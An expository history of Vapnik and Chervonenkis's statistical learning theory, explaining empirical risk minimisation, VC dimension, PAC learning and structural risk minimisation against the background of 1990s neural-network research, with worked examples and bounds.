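# Vapnik's statistical learning theory and the turn away from neural networks in the 1990s

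## What were neural networks, and what did they lack, around 1990?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule chosen to fit a limited number of examples will predict new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow in the 1960s and early 1970s. For two decades their work had little influence on the people who built learning machines. In the 1990s Vapnik, by then in the United States, used the theory to argue for a new method, the support vector machine, and much of machine-learning research turned away from neural networks, which had caused most of the excitement in the late 1980s. The theory's role in that turn is less clear than the sequence of events suggests. To judge it fairly, we first need to know what neural networks could do around 1990 and what their users could not explain about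 them.

### Learning from labelled digits

Reading handwritten digits was a popular test problem at the time. The input is a small greyscale picture of one digit. A picture of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of d = 256 numbers, each giving the darkness of one pixel. The label is the correct digit, 0 to 9, supplied by a person. A classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a label. In supervised learning, a program starts with a fixed set of classifiers, usually given by a single formula with many adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), and searches for the values that best fit ℓ labelled examples, called the training set.

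To judge which network is best, we need a loss, which measures how bad one answer is. For classification, the obvious choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the training set is called the empirical risk, or training error. But the user cares about the risk, which is the expected loss on new data from the same source. For digits, this is the probability of misreading the next one. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody knows the distribution the digits come from. Practitioners estimate it by counting mistakes on a test set of labelled examples that they keep out of training.

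All this assumes that old and new examples have something in common. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (2000) assumes that they are independent draws from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. Real data can easily violate this assumption. The US standards institute NIST had issued two collections of digits, one for training and one for testing, but Census Bureau employees had written the first and high-school students the second, and the students' digits were much harder to read. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) therefore mixed the two collections to make new training and test sets, with no student's digits in both.

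The result was MNIST, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, usually 28 by 28 pixels. The other dataset that recurs in this history is the US Postal Service set, which contains 9,298 digits from zip codes on mail that passed through the Buffalo post office. The training set has 7,291 of them and the test set has 2,007.

A function can have a low training error and still have a high risk. A program could store all 7,291 training pictures with their labels and answer "0" to any other picture. Its training error would be zero, but it would be useless. In milder versions of this failure, called overfitting, a function fits the accidental features of the training set so closely that it does badly on new examples.

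### From the perceptron to the convolutional network

The simplest classifier worth training is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold b. With two classes, the sign of w·x − b gives the answer. The classifier therefore divides the space of all pictures in two with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in d dimensions. For ten digits, one computes ten such sums, one for each digit, and takes the largest. On MNIST this requires 7,850 parameters, and LeCun and colleagues measured a test error of 12%.

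Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from around 1960, was a program that found the weights of such a classifier by correcting mistakes. The two classes are labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and all weights start at zero. The program takes the training examples one at a time. If the current weights misclassify an example x, it adds y·x to them; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. In 1962 Novikoff proved that if every input lies within a distance R of the origin, and some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with every example more than ρ away from it, the procedure finishes after at most R²/ρ² corrections. The number of input dimensions does not appear in this formula, which later mattered a great deal to Vapnik.

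Rosenblatt's full design had several layers of these units, each layer feeding the next. Vapnik recounts that nobody in the 1960s knew how to adjust all the layers at once, so Rosenblatt kept the earlier ones fixed and trained only the last unit. The machine could therefore learn how much weight to give each existing feature of the picture, but it could not learn new features.

Units between input and output whose weights change in training form a hidden layer. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used a small example to show why such units are needed. The network had to detect whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so no weighted sum of the inputs can detect symmetry. Two hidden units are enough, and the training procedure found suitable weights after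 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

That procedure was gradient descent with backpropagation. The old threshold units had an output that jumped from −1 to +1, so a slight change in a weight usually altered nothing, and the slope of the error was either zero or undefined. The remedy was to replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. Now a smooth measure of error, such as

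E = ½ Σ (o − y)²,

with o the network's output, y the desired output and the sum running over all outputs and examples, has a slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w. Gradient descent changes each weight by −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small positive number, and repeats. Backpropagation is an economical way to compute all the slopes together. A forward pass works out the output of every unit, layer by layer. A backward pass then starts from the errors at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, so that each layer's slopes come from those already computed for the layer above. Control engineers had published the idea in the early 1960s, and several people rediscovered it for neural networks in the mid-1980s, Yann LeCun among them.

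A convolutional network has some knowledge about pictures built into its connections. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes one trained on postal digits. Each unit in its first layer is connected only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A block of 576 such units covers the whole picture, and all of them share the same 26 weights, so they detect the same small feature, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. The next layer averages neighbouring outputs, which makes the exact position of the feature matter less, and then the two kinds of layer repeat. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. It was designed this way because a fully connected network, the team wrote, would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly".

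Decision trees, which have no units or layers, matter later in this history. A tree classifies an example through a series of tests, each usually on a single input, such as whether a pixel is darker than a certain value. Each result leads to another test or to a final label. The usual training method grows the tree from the top, choosing at every branch the test that best separates the training examples there by label. A tree grown far enough will fit almost any training set perfectly, so trees overfit easily.

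### What backpropagation promised and what it left open

Hopes for neural networks after 1986 rested on the hidden layer. In another experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to answer questions such as "Who is Colin's aunt?" about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network answered the remaining four correctly. One hidden unit encoded a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although neither was in the input. Four test cases are very few, but if networks could find their own features, engineers would no longer have to design them by hand for each new problem, which took up most of the labour in pattern recognition. Within a few years people had applied backpropagation to turning text into speech sounds, predicting the structure of proteins and playing backgammon.

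On the postal digits, a more serious test, the network of Le Cun and colleagues made errors on 1.1% of its training set and 3.4% of its test set after 30 passes through the data, which took about three days on a workstation. They considered this result state of the art. The test set included 700 printed digits, and all the errors were on handwritten ones, so the error rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6%. Vapnik describes backpropagation as the perceptron's "second birth", though he thought it conceptually less important than the first.

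Much of this, including the choice of network size, rested on trial and error, which should have worried a careful user. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) describes the normal practice as choosing a network by an educated guess, using backpropagation to fit as many training examples as possible, and hoping that the network will predict well on new ones, a hope "not always realized". The postal network came from pruning an earlier one with four times as many free parameters. A rule of thumb from the engineer Bernard Widrow set the number of examples at roughly the number of weights divided by the acceptable error, or ten examples per weight for an error of 10%. Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice. Yet the postal network had only 9,840 training examples, fewer than four per free parameter, while the rule would have required about 76,000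 to reach an error of 3.4%.

Ordinary fully connected networks departed much further from the rule. In 1998, twelve years after backpropagation became popular, LeCun and colleagues reported training one with 300 hidden units on MNIST. It had nearly 240,000 weights for 60,000 examples, and its test error was 4.7%. A network with 1,000 hidden units, and more than three times as many weights, had a slightly lower error of 4.5%. The researchers called it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many free parameters did this well, and guessed that gradient descent keeps the network simple early in training because it starts from small weights.

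Training can also stop in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves but that may be far worse than the best one. This happens because gradient descent only moves in directions that reduce the error. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the most obvious drawback of their method, but added that in their experience it rarely caused problems. They had found poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections seemed to let training get around them. LeCun and colleagues reported the same experience and admitted that there was no theoretical explanation for it.

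Vapnik was more critical. The main problems he listed with neural networks included their many local minima, the dependence of the result on the starting weights, slow convergence, and a scaling factor in the sigmoid that users had to set by rules of thumb. He concluded that they "are not well-controlled learning machines", though he granted that they gave good results in many applications. He was recommending a rival method, whose training problem has no false minima. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much a missing guarantee should count against a method that usually worked.

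The gap between training error and test error seems to me the deepest of these problems, because the other two feed into it.

 A larger network can fit the training set better and may also overfit it more. LeCun and colleagues summarise what theory and experiment had found by the late 1990s in an approximate formula:

test error − training error ≈ k (h/ℓ)^α,

where h is a measure of the machine's effective capacity, meaning roughly how rich a set of functions it can produce, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. More examples narrow the gap and more capacity widens it. The formula gives the shape of the curve but no figure for a particular network until someone has measured the constants. A test set would reveal the error afterwards, at the price of labelled examples that could have gone into training. Many researchers had also seen test error fall, reach a minimum and rise again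 while training error went on falling, so that even the moment to stop was a matter of judgement.

Guarantees in advance existed, but they required too many training examples. Baum and Haussler used mathematics from Vapnik and Chervonenkis to prove one for networks of threshold units. For a network with 1,000 weights and 50 units, and a target error of 10%, their formula requires about three million training examples, compared with ten thousand under Widrow's rule. Baum and Haussler were sure that the constant in their formula was too large.

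### Moscow and Holmdel

Vapnik earned a mathematics degree in Samarkand in 1958 and worked at the Institute of Control Sciences from 1961 to 1990, according to Royal Holloway's *Professor Vladimir Vapnik*. Chervonenkis, two years younger, came there from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Both joined Alexander Lerner's laboratory in the early 1960s, when few people worked on pattern recognition. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik* dates their first method, the "generalized portrait", to 1962–1971 and their central theorem to 1968. The theorem states when observed frequencies converge to probabilities for infinitely many events at once. They also worked on medical diagnosis with the Soviet cancer centre and on mapping ore deposits. Chervonenkis stayed at the institute, later also held a professorship at Royal Holloway in London, and died in 2014.

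In 1990 Vapnik moved to AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. Some researchers in the West already knew his work. An English translation of his 1979 book had been out since 1982, and Baum and Haussler drew on it before he left Moscow. ETHW's *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, a biography on an engineering-history site, exaggerates when it says his research was unknown in the West until he moved.

The department Vapnik joined, under Larry Jackel, was one of the strongest neural-network groups anywhere. Its members had been working on machine reading of zip codes since at least 1988, at first with a mixture of classical techniques and neural networks. LeCun arrived that year, and the convolutional network followed in 1989, trained on a simulator he had written with Léon Bottou. The group also included Corinna Cortes, who later worked with Vapnik on the support vector machine, and Isabelle Guyon,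 who had compared neural networks with older statistical methods as a doctoral student in Paris. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon remembers a stimulating and competitive place where "everybody was working on multi-layer Perceptrons". Her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building special hardware for these networks. She shared an office with Vapnik, who was arguing for an algorithm he had devised in the 1960s, and the two had heated discussions.

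Vapnik soon began testing his ideas on the group's handwritten digits too. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) illustrated his ideas with zip-code recognition. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, by Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, used these ideas to adjust the capacity of linear classifiers to the number of training digits.

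## When does minimising error on the training data lead to low error on new data?

Backpropagation and the perceptron procedure both adjust a function to fit the training examples, but their users could only hope that it would do well on new ones. In the 1991 paper that he illustrated with zip codes, Vapnik complained that the field had many such algorithms but no clear mathematical statement of the learning problem and no general principle for solving it. His statement of the problem has three components. A generator produces inputs x, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution P(x). A supervisor returns an output y for each x, according to a conditional distribution P(y|x), which is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can compute any function f(x, w) in some set, where w stands for its weights. Learning means using ℓ pairs (x, y) to choose the function in the set that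 best predicts the supervisor's outputs.

For the postal digits, the generator is everyone who writes zip codes on envelopes, and the supervisor is the person who labels the pictures. The supervisor is a distribution rather than a function because the same scrawl can be a 4 from one writer and a 9 from another, so some error may be unavoidable. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best guess of a person's sex from that height is wrong 40% of the time (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label for every x, and no rule has a lower probability of error.

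With L(y, f(x, w)) as the loss on one example, the risk is

R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y),

and the empirical risk is the average over the training set,

E(w) = (1/ℓ) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w)).

We want the w with the lowest R, but we can only compute E. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle of choosing the w with the lowest E and trusting that its R will be low too.

Statisticians had long used this principle without naming it. Least squares fits a curve by minimising the sum of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))², which is ERM with the squared difference as the loss. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to estimate a probability density p(x, w), selects the w that makes the observed data most probable. It maximises the product of the p(xᵢ, w), which is equivalent to minimising the average of −ln p(xᵢ, w), so it is ERM with −ln p as the loss. Vapnik concluded in *An Overview of Statistical Learning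 Theory* (1999) that any theory of ERM also applies to these methods.

Vapnik did change the goal, however. Classical statistics tries to identify the true function, so it judges an estimate by how close its parameters w are to the true ones. In his lecture slides, *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik calls his own goal imitation, which means finding a function whose risk is close to the lowest in the set, whatever the value of w. This suits neural networks, where very different weights can give the same predictions.

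### Why the law of large numbers is not enough

Suppose somebody fixes a classifier before seeing any data. Each example is then an independent trial in which the classifier errs with probability R(w), and E(w) is the observed frequency of errors. By the law of large numbers, the frequency approaches the probability as ℓ grows. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the speed:

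P(|R(w) − E(w)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ℓε²).

This is why the error on a test set is a good estimate of the risk. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so with 95% probability the error measured on them is within 1.4 percentage points of the risk. This holds for any classifier, however complicated, and any distribution of images, as long as nobody used the test images to choose the classifier.

This condition fails on the training set because ERM used those examples to choose the classifier. Suppose there are ten training examples and 1,000 classifiers that all guess by tossing a coin. Each classifier has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. ERM will then pick a classifier with no training errors, but its risk is still 50%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each classifier separately, but ERM picks the one whose training error most understates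 its risk.

When the set of functions is infinite, more data may not help at all. Suppose that for every possible training set, the set of functions contains a classifier that has memorised it, like the program that stores all 7,291 postal digits. ERM can then always pick the classifier that memorised its training data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example with two equally common labels in which the risk of such a classifier stays at one half however large ℓ becomes.

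### Consistency and uniform convergence

ERM is consistent for a set of functions if the risk of the function it picks approaches the lowest risk in the set as ℓ grows. Vapnik also requires its training error to approach the same value. To find out when this happens, let w₁ be the function with the lowest training error and w₀ the one with the lowest risk. Then

R(w₁) − R(w₀) = [R(w₁) − E(w₁)] + [E(w₁) − E(w₀)] + [E(w₀) − R(w₀)].

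The middle bracket is never positive, because no function has a lower training error than w₁. In the last bracket, w₀ does not depend on the data, so the ordinary law of large numbers takes it to zero. Only the first bracket can cause trouble, since w₁ changes with the training set. One way to control it is to control every function that could turn out to be w₁:

P(sup [R(w) − E(w)] > ε) → 0 as ℓ → ∞, for every ε > 0,

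where sup means the largest value over the whole set. This is one-sided uniform convergence. The two-sided version puts the absolute value |R(w) − E(w)| in the brackets.

Uniform convergence is sufficient for consistency. In 1989 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the one-sided version is also necessary, provided the risks in the set are bounded. Vapnik calls this the key theorem of learning theory. His 1991 paper gave the two-sided version as the necessary condition, which is slightly stronger than needed. A function whose training error is higher than its true risk does no harm, because the higher error does not lead ERM to pick it.

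The theorem also needs a stricter definition of consistency, because ERM can succeed for a trivial reason. If ERM fails for a set of functions, adding one function whose loss is lower than that of all the others on every possible example makes it succeed. ERM will then always pick the new function, which is the best one, although the training errors of the others are as misleading as before. Vapnik's remedy, according to lecture slides on his book by the Grupo Inteligencia Computacional at the University of the Basque Country, is to require that for every number c, the lowest training error among the functions whose risk is above c converges to the lowest risk among them.

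This definition makes uniform convergence necessary. If uniform convergence fails, then for arbitrarily large samples there is a fair chance that some function's training error is more than ε below its risk. Since the risks are bounded, we can divide the functions into a finite number of bands, each containing risks that differ by at most ε/2. At least one band must repeatedly contain such a function as the sample grows. If we remove all functions with risks below that band, the lowest training error among the rest is repeatedly at least ε/2 below their lowest risk, so ERM is not consistent in the strict sense.

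Vapnik concluded from the theorem that any analysis of whether ERM converges must be a worst-case analysis, because convergence depends on the most misleading function in the set. This is right for ERM in his strict sense, but it does not cover every way of learning. In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues discuss problems where learning is possible without uniform convergence, in some cases only with a rule other than ERM. They add that an ordinary classification or regression problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds.

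### From one function to infinitely many

We now need a way to tell whether a given set of functions has this property, and how large ℓ must be. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had answered the main part of this question in a three-page note of 1968, two decades before the key theorem. Bottou (2013) reports in *In hindsight* that they already described a uniform law of large numbers as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms" in the note's introduction. The mathematician Richard Dudley called the results very interesting in a 1969 review. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). The paper is about events in general. Here, the event is that a given classifier makes a mistake, its probability is the risk, and its relative frequency is the training error.

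With finitely many functions, the argument is short. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If the set contains m functions, Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives

P(sup |R(w) − E(w)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2m exp(−2ℓε²).

The exponential shrinks so fast that m can be very large. With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points for a single function and 3 points for a million functions at once.

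For infinitely many functions, the sum in the union bound is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound is also wasteful because it counts two nearly identical lines as separate chances of being misled, even though they make the same mistakes on almost any sample. It would be better to count only functions that differ on the sample. This is difficult because the risk R(w) depends on what the function does everywhere, not only on the sample.

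Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this with a second, imaginary sample of ℓ examples, now usually known as the ghost sample. Let E′(w) be the average loss on it. They proved that if ℓ ≥ 2/ε², then

P(sup |R(w) − E(w)| > ε) ≤ 2 P(sup |E(w) − E′(w)| > ε/2).

Suppose some function's error on the first sample differs from its risk by more than ε. The function was picked without using the second sample, so the law of large numbers applies to its error there. With a probability of at least one half, that error is within ε/2 of the risk, and then the function's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. This difference depends only on the 2ℓ examples and how the function labels them, not on the unknown risk. However many functions there are, they can label 2ℓ points in at most 2^(2ℓ) ways, because each point gets one of two labels.

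Let N(r) be the largest number of different ways in which the functions can label any r points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called this the growth function. For the last step, fix the 2ℓ examples and one way of labelling them, and shuffle the examples at random between the two samples. The draws are independent and from the same distribution, so shuffling changes no probabilities. A lopsided split, with the error rates in the two halves more than ε/2 apart, has a probability of at most 2 exp(−ε²ℓ/8). There are at most N(2ℓ) labellings, so by the union bound and the factor of 2 from the ghost sample,

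P(sup |R(w) − E(w)| > ε) ≤ 4 N(2ℓ) exp(−ε²ℓ/8).

Whether the bound is useful depends on how fast N grows. If the functions can label any number of points in every way, N(2ℓ) = 2^(2ℓ) grows faster than the exponential shrinks, and the bound is useless. If N grows only like a power of ℓ, the bound goes to zero as ℓ increases, and uniform convergence follows, whatever the distribution of the data.

### The VC dimension

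There is nothing in between. Either N(r) = 2^r for every r, or N(r) grows no faster than a power of r. A set of functions shatters a set of points if it can label them in all possible ways, and the VC dimension h is the largest number of points that it can shatter. If there is no largest number, h is infinite. When h is finite,

N(r) ≤ C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, h) ≤ (er/h)^h for r ≥ h,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of r, and e is 2.718…. With h = 3, for instance, the functions can label 20 points in at most 1,351 ways, out of more than a million possible ones.

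The proof is by induction on the number of points, r. Each labelling of the first r − 1 points extends to the last point in either one way or two. The total number of labellings of all r points is therefore the number of labellings of the first r − 1, plus the number of those that extend in two ways. The labellings that extend in two ways cannot shatter h of the first r − 1 points, because adding the last point would then give h + 1 shattered points. So if the formula holds for r − 1 points, the first number is at most the formula's value for r − 1 and h, and the second is at most its value for r − 1 and h − 1. These two values add up to the formula's value for r and h, by the rule that builds Pascal's triangle.

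Several people found this result independently, and it is now usually named after Vapnik, Chervonenkis, Sauer and Shelah. The 1971 paper gave a slightly weaker version, with an exponent one higher than necessary. Norbert Sauer, who published the best possible bound in 1972, told Bottou that he got the question from the mathematician Paul Erdős but did not remember where Erdős had come across it. Bottou suspects that the 1968 note and Dudley's review prompted the question.

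The value of h is often easy to work out by hand. For example, one class of classifiers labels points on a line +1 inside an interval and −1 outside it. This class has h = 2 because it can shatter any two points but no set of three, since an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

For straight lines in the plane, h = 3. If three points are not on one line, a line can put all of them on one side or separate any one from the other two. Either side can be the positive one, so lines can produce all eight labellings. No set of four points allows every labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three of them are on one line, no line separates the middle one from the outer two.

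In d dimensions, hyperplanes have h = d + 1. They shatter the origin and the d points that lie one unit along each axis. The threshold b sets the label of the origin, and each weight can then be adjusted to set the label of one other point without affecting the rest. No set of d + 2 points can be shattered, because any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane can separate those groups. A linear classifier for 16 by 16 pixel images therefore has h = 257.

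A hyperplane has d weights and a threshold, so here h is the number of parameters. In general, however, the two can differ. In a standard example, which Vapnik also uses, the functions sign(sin(ax)) on the line have a single parameter a but an infinite h. Suppose we want the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to have the labels −, + and −. The choice a = 1011π works because ax is then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and the sine is negative just past an odd multiple of π and positive just past an even one. The digits of a encode the labels, and adding digits extends this to any number of points. Sets with many parameters can also have a small h, which later became important for the margin.

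The number of functions in a set is also a poor measure of its capacity, because the VC dimension h can be far below log₂ m, its upper bound for a set of m functions. If every pixel is either black or white, there are only finitely many distinct linear classifiers on d pixels. The logarithm of their number grows like d², but their VC dimension is at most d + 1.

The main result, as Vapnik states it, is that ERM is consistent for every distribution if and only if h is finite. For one particular distribution, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient for two-sided uniform convergence. It replaces the maximum in the growth function with an average over samples, and requires the expected log₂ of the number of labellings, divided by ℓ, to go to zero. A memorising classifier would satisfy this if the same few pictures kept recurring. The condition is hard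 to check, however, because it depends on the distribution, which the user does not know.

### How good are the guarantees?

The bound is easier to use if one fixes the probability of failure η and solves for the gap. The version in Vapnik's 1991 paper is that with a probability of at least 1 − η, for all functions in the set at once,

R(w) ≤ E(w) + √[(h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln η) / ℓ].

Vapnik called the square root the confidence interval, but "confidence term" is clearer because it is a single number added to the training error. For a linear classifier with ten inputs, h = 11. If ℓ = 10,000 and η = 0.05, then 2ℓ/h is about 1,818 and its logarithm is 7.51, so the numerator is 11 × 8.51 + 3.00 = 96.6. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a confidence term of about 0.10. If this classifier makes errors on 2% of the training examples, its risk is almost certainly below 12%. The constants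 in the 1971 proof would give a term of 0.28.

Lowering η from one in twenty to one in a million increases certainty but raises the term only from 0.098 to 0.104. Greater accuracy requires far more data. Halving the term takes about 45,000 examples instead of 10,000. When the training error is zero, another inequality in the same paper applies and reduces the gap from 0.10 to about 0.04.

The bound soon becomes uninformative for larger sets of functions. Consider a linear classifier that separates one MNIST digit from the other nine, using all 784 pixels. With h = 785 and ℓ = 60,000, the term is 0.28. This is a very weak guarantee, since always answering "no" is wrong only about 10% of the time. Now suppose a richer set has h = 60,000, equal to the number of training examples. The numerator is 60,000 × (ln 2 + 1) + 3, or about 101,600, and the term is 1.3. Since an error rate cannot exceed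 1, this bound is vacuous. The term reaches 1 once h is about 37% of ℓ, which became a problem for the theory when large networks returned.

When a bound is vacuous, the classifier may still be good, but this argument cannot show it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention two reasons why such bounds are often loose. The bounds must hold for every distribution, including very strange ones that never occur in practice, and for the worst function in the set, which a sensible learning method has no particular tendency to pick.

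### The same question in computer science

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, wanted to find out what can be learned in a reasonable number of steps, as the theory of computation had done for what can be calculated. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) considered concepts that can be written as logical formulas in true-or-false variables. By his definition, a class of concepts is learnable if a single algorithm can, for any concept in the class and any distribution of examples, produce with high probability a program that is rarely wrong. The number of steps must grow no faster than a power of the number of variables, the size of the concept and the accuracy required. This became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

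"Probably" and "approximately" correspond to the η and ε of the Moscow theory, and both theories allow any distribution. The limit on computing time was new, and Valiant used an argument from cryptography to show why it matters. With a good code, anyone who has the key can encode messages quickly, but others can't work out the encoding function, even after seeing the encoded form of many messages they chose themselves. An efficient learning algorithm for all functions that are easy to compute would break every such code. So if good codes exist, some functions that are easy to compute are impossible to learn in a reasonable time, however many examples there are. Valiant also found learning algorithms for three kinds of logical formula. One kind was a list of conditions that must all hold, each an "or" of at most a fixed number of simple statements, and its algorithm needed only positive examples.

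In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, joined the two theories. They assumed, as Valiant had, that the labels come from some concept in the class, so that a function with zero training error always exists. Leaving computing time aside at first, they proved that a class is learnable, with a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Any method that returns a function in the class with zero training error will then do. To reach a risk of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − η, it needs no more than the larger of

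(4/ε) log₂(2/η) and (8h/ε) log₂(13/ε)

examples. For h = 11, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this is about 6,200.

They also proved that no method can learn from too few examples. Suppose that a class shatters 2ℓ points, that all of these are equally likely, and that the learner sees ℓ examples. At least half of the points are then missing from the training set, and since every labelling of them is possible, the learner can only guess their labels. For some concept in the class, the expected error is therefore at least a quarter. If h is infinite, this argument applies for every ℓ, so no number of examples is enough. If h is finite, a similar argument gives a minimum number of examples, which is 27 for the figures above. The number needed for h = 11 is therefore between 27 and 6,200. The theory is much more useful for showing how the number of examples must grow with h than for deciding how many to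 collect. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues later raised the minimum in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, so that it matches the maximum apart from constants and a logarithm.

An argument tailored to a particular problem can require far fewer examples than the general one. Blumer and colleagues consider learning what counts as a medium build, defined by a range of heights and a range of weights, which together form a rectangle. The method is to draw the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so any error falls in the strips along the true rectangle's four sides. If each of four strips with probability ε/4 contains at least one example, the total error is below ε, and (4/ε) ln(4/η) examples make this very likely. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is 176 examples, whereas the general formula, with h = 4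 for rectangles, requires about 2,250.

Once computing time is considered, finite h is no longer enough, because the learner must also find a function that fits the data. Linear programming, a standard technique for satisfying many linear inequalities at once, can find a hyperplane that fits in polynomial time, but the perceptron procedure can take exponentially long in bad cases.

### What the theory assumes and leaves out

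All these results assume that the data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the data break this assumption, as the original NIST digits did, the results guarantee nothing, whatever the value of h. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example from drug discovery, where chemists choose carefully which compounds to test because laboratory tests are expensive. The labelled compounds are therefore not a random sample of the compounds they want predictions for.

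The bounds above apply to problems with two labels, where all methods that minimise training error need about the same number of examples. According to *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, when there are many classes, some of these methods can need far more examples than others, depending on how they choose among functions that fit the training data equally well.

Vapnik's side of the theory does not address computation. ERM is the principle of choosing the function with the lowest training error, but it does not supply an algorithm for finding that function. In a network with hidden layers, backpropagation may stop at a function whose training error is above the minimum, and the theory does not show how far above. The bound still holds for that function, because it holds for all functions in the set at once.

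The theory does not cover the quality of the best function in the set either. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split the excess risk of a trained classifier, compared with the Bayes classifier, into two parts:

R(w₁) − R(Bayes) = [R(w₁) − R(w₀)] + [R(w₀) − R(Bayes)].

The first part is the estimation error, which comes from having only a finite sample, and the second is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the set. Consistency guarantees only that the estimation error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. If the set contains only the function that answers "0" to every picture, ERM is consistent but the classifier is useless.

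In his 2020 lecture slides, *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, Vapnik still wrote that one can minimise risk from data if and only if h is finite. This is true if the set of functions is fixed and the same number of examples must be enough for every distribution, but it is not true of learning in general. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture, or the majority label among the k most similar ones. It does not choose from a fixed set with finite h, and with k = 1 it can fit any labels. Yet Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows with the number of examples ℓ, but more slowly than ℓ, the method's risk approaches that of the Bayes classifier for every distribution. The number of examples this takes cannot be guaranteed in advance.

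With a limited number of examples, one has to compromise on how rich a set of classifiers to use. Devroye (1988) wanted a set rich enough to come close to the Bayes rule, but not so rich that it contains a perfect fit to any data. For a set fixed in advance, the VC bound on the gap between training error and error on new data gets looser as the set gets richer, but the bound does not help the user decide how rich the set should be.

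## How did Vapnik propose to choose how complex a model should be?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation (SRM) in a 1974 book in Russian. SRM chooses the VC dimension along with the function. ERM minimises only the training error, which is reasonable when there are so many examples that the confidence term hardly matters. SRM is meant for small samples, which Vapnik defined as those where ℓ/h is below about 20.

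The user first arranges the functions in nested sets S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Sₙ, each adding functions to the previous one, with rising VC dimensions h₁ < h₂ < … < hₙ. In each set, the user finds the function with the lowest training error and adds the set's confidence term to that error. Vapnik called the sum the guaranteed risk, and SRM picks the function with the lowest guaranteed risk.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 training examples and five sets.

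| Set | VC dimension h | Lowest training error | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 5 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| S₂ | 20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | **0.29** |
| S₃ | 80 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| S₄ | 320 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| S₅ | 1,280 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

ERM on the largest set would pick a function with no training errors, but the bound guarantees only that its risk is below 69%. SRM picks the function from S₂. That function misclassifies 16% of the training examples, but its risk is almost certainly below 29%. If there were 100,000 examples and the training errors stayed the same, the confidence terms would shrink to little more than a third of their size, and SRM would pick the function from S₃ instead. All five bounds have to hold at once, so the calculation allows each a 1% chance of failing, which keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most 5%.

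The user must fix the sets before looking at the data. Otherwise they could find a function that fits the training set perfectly, put it alone in S₁, and claim a guarantee with almost no confidence term.

SRM can also handle collections of functions that are too rich for ERM. Each set must have a finite h, but their union may have an infinite one. Vapnik reports a theorem that the risk under SRM converges to the lowest risk in the whole collection, whatever the distribution. The method may move to larger sets as ℓ grows, provided that h ln ℓ / ℓ goes to zero.

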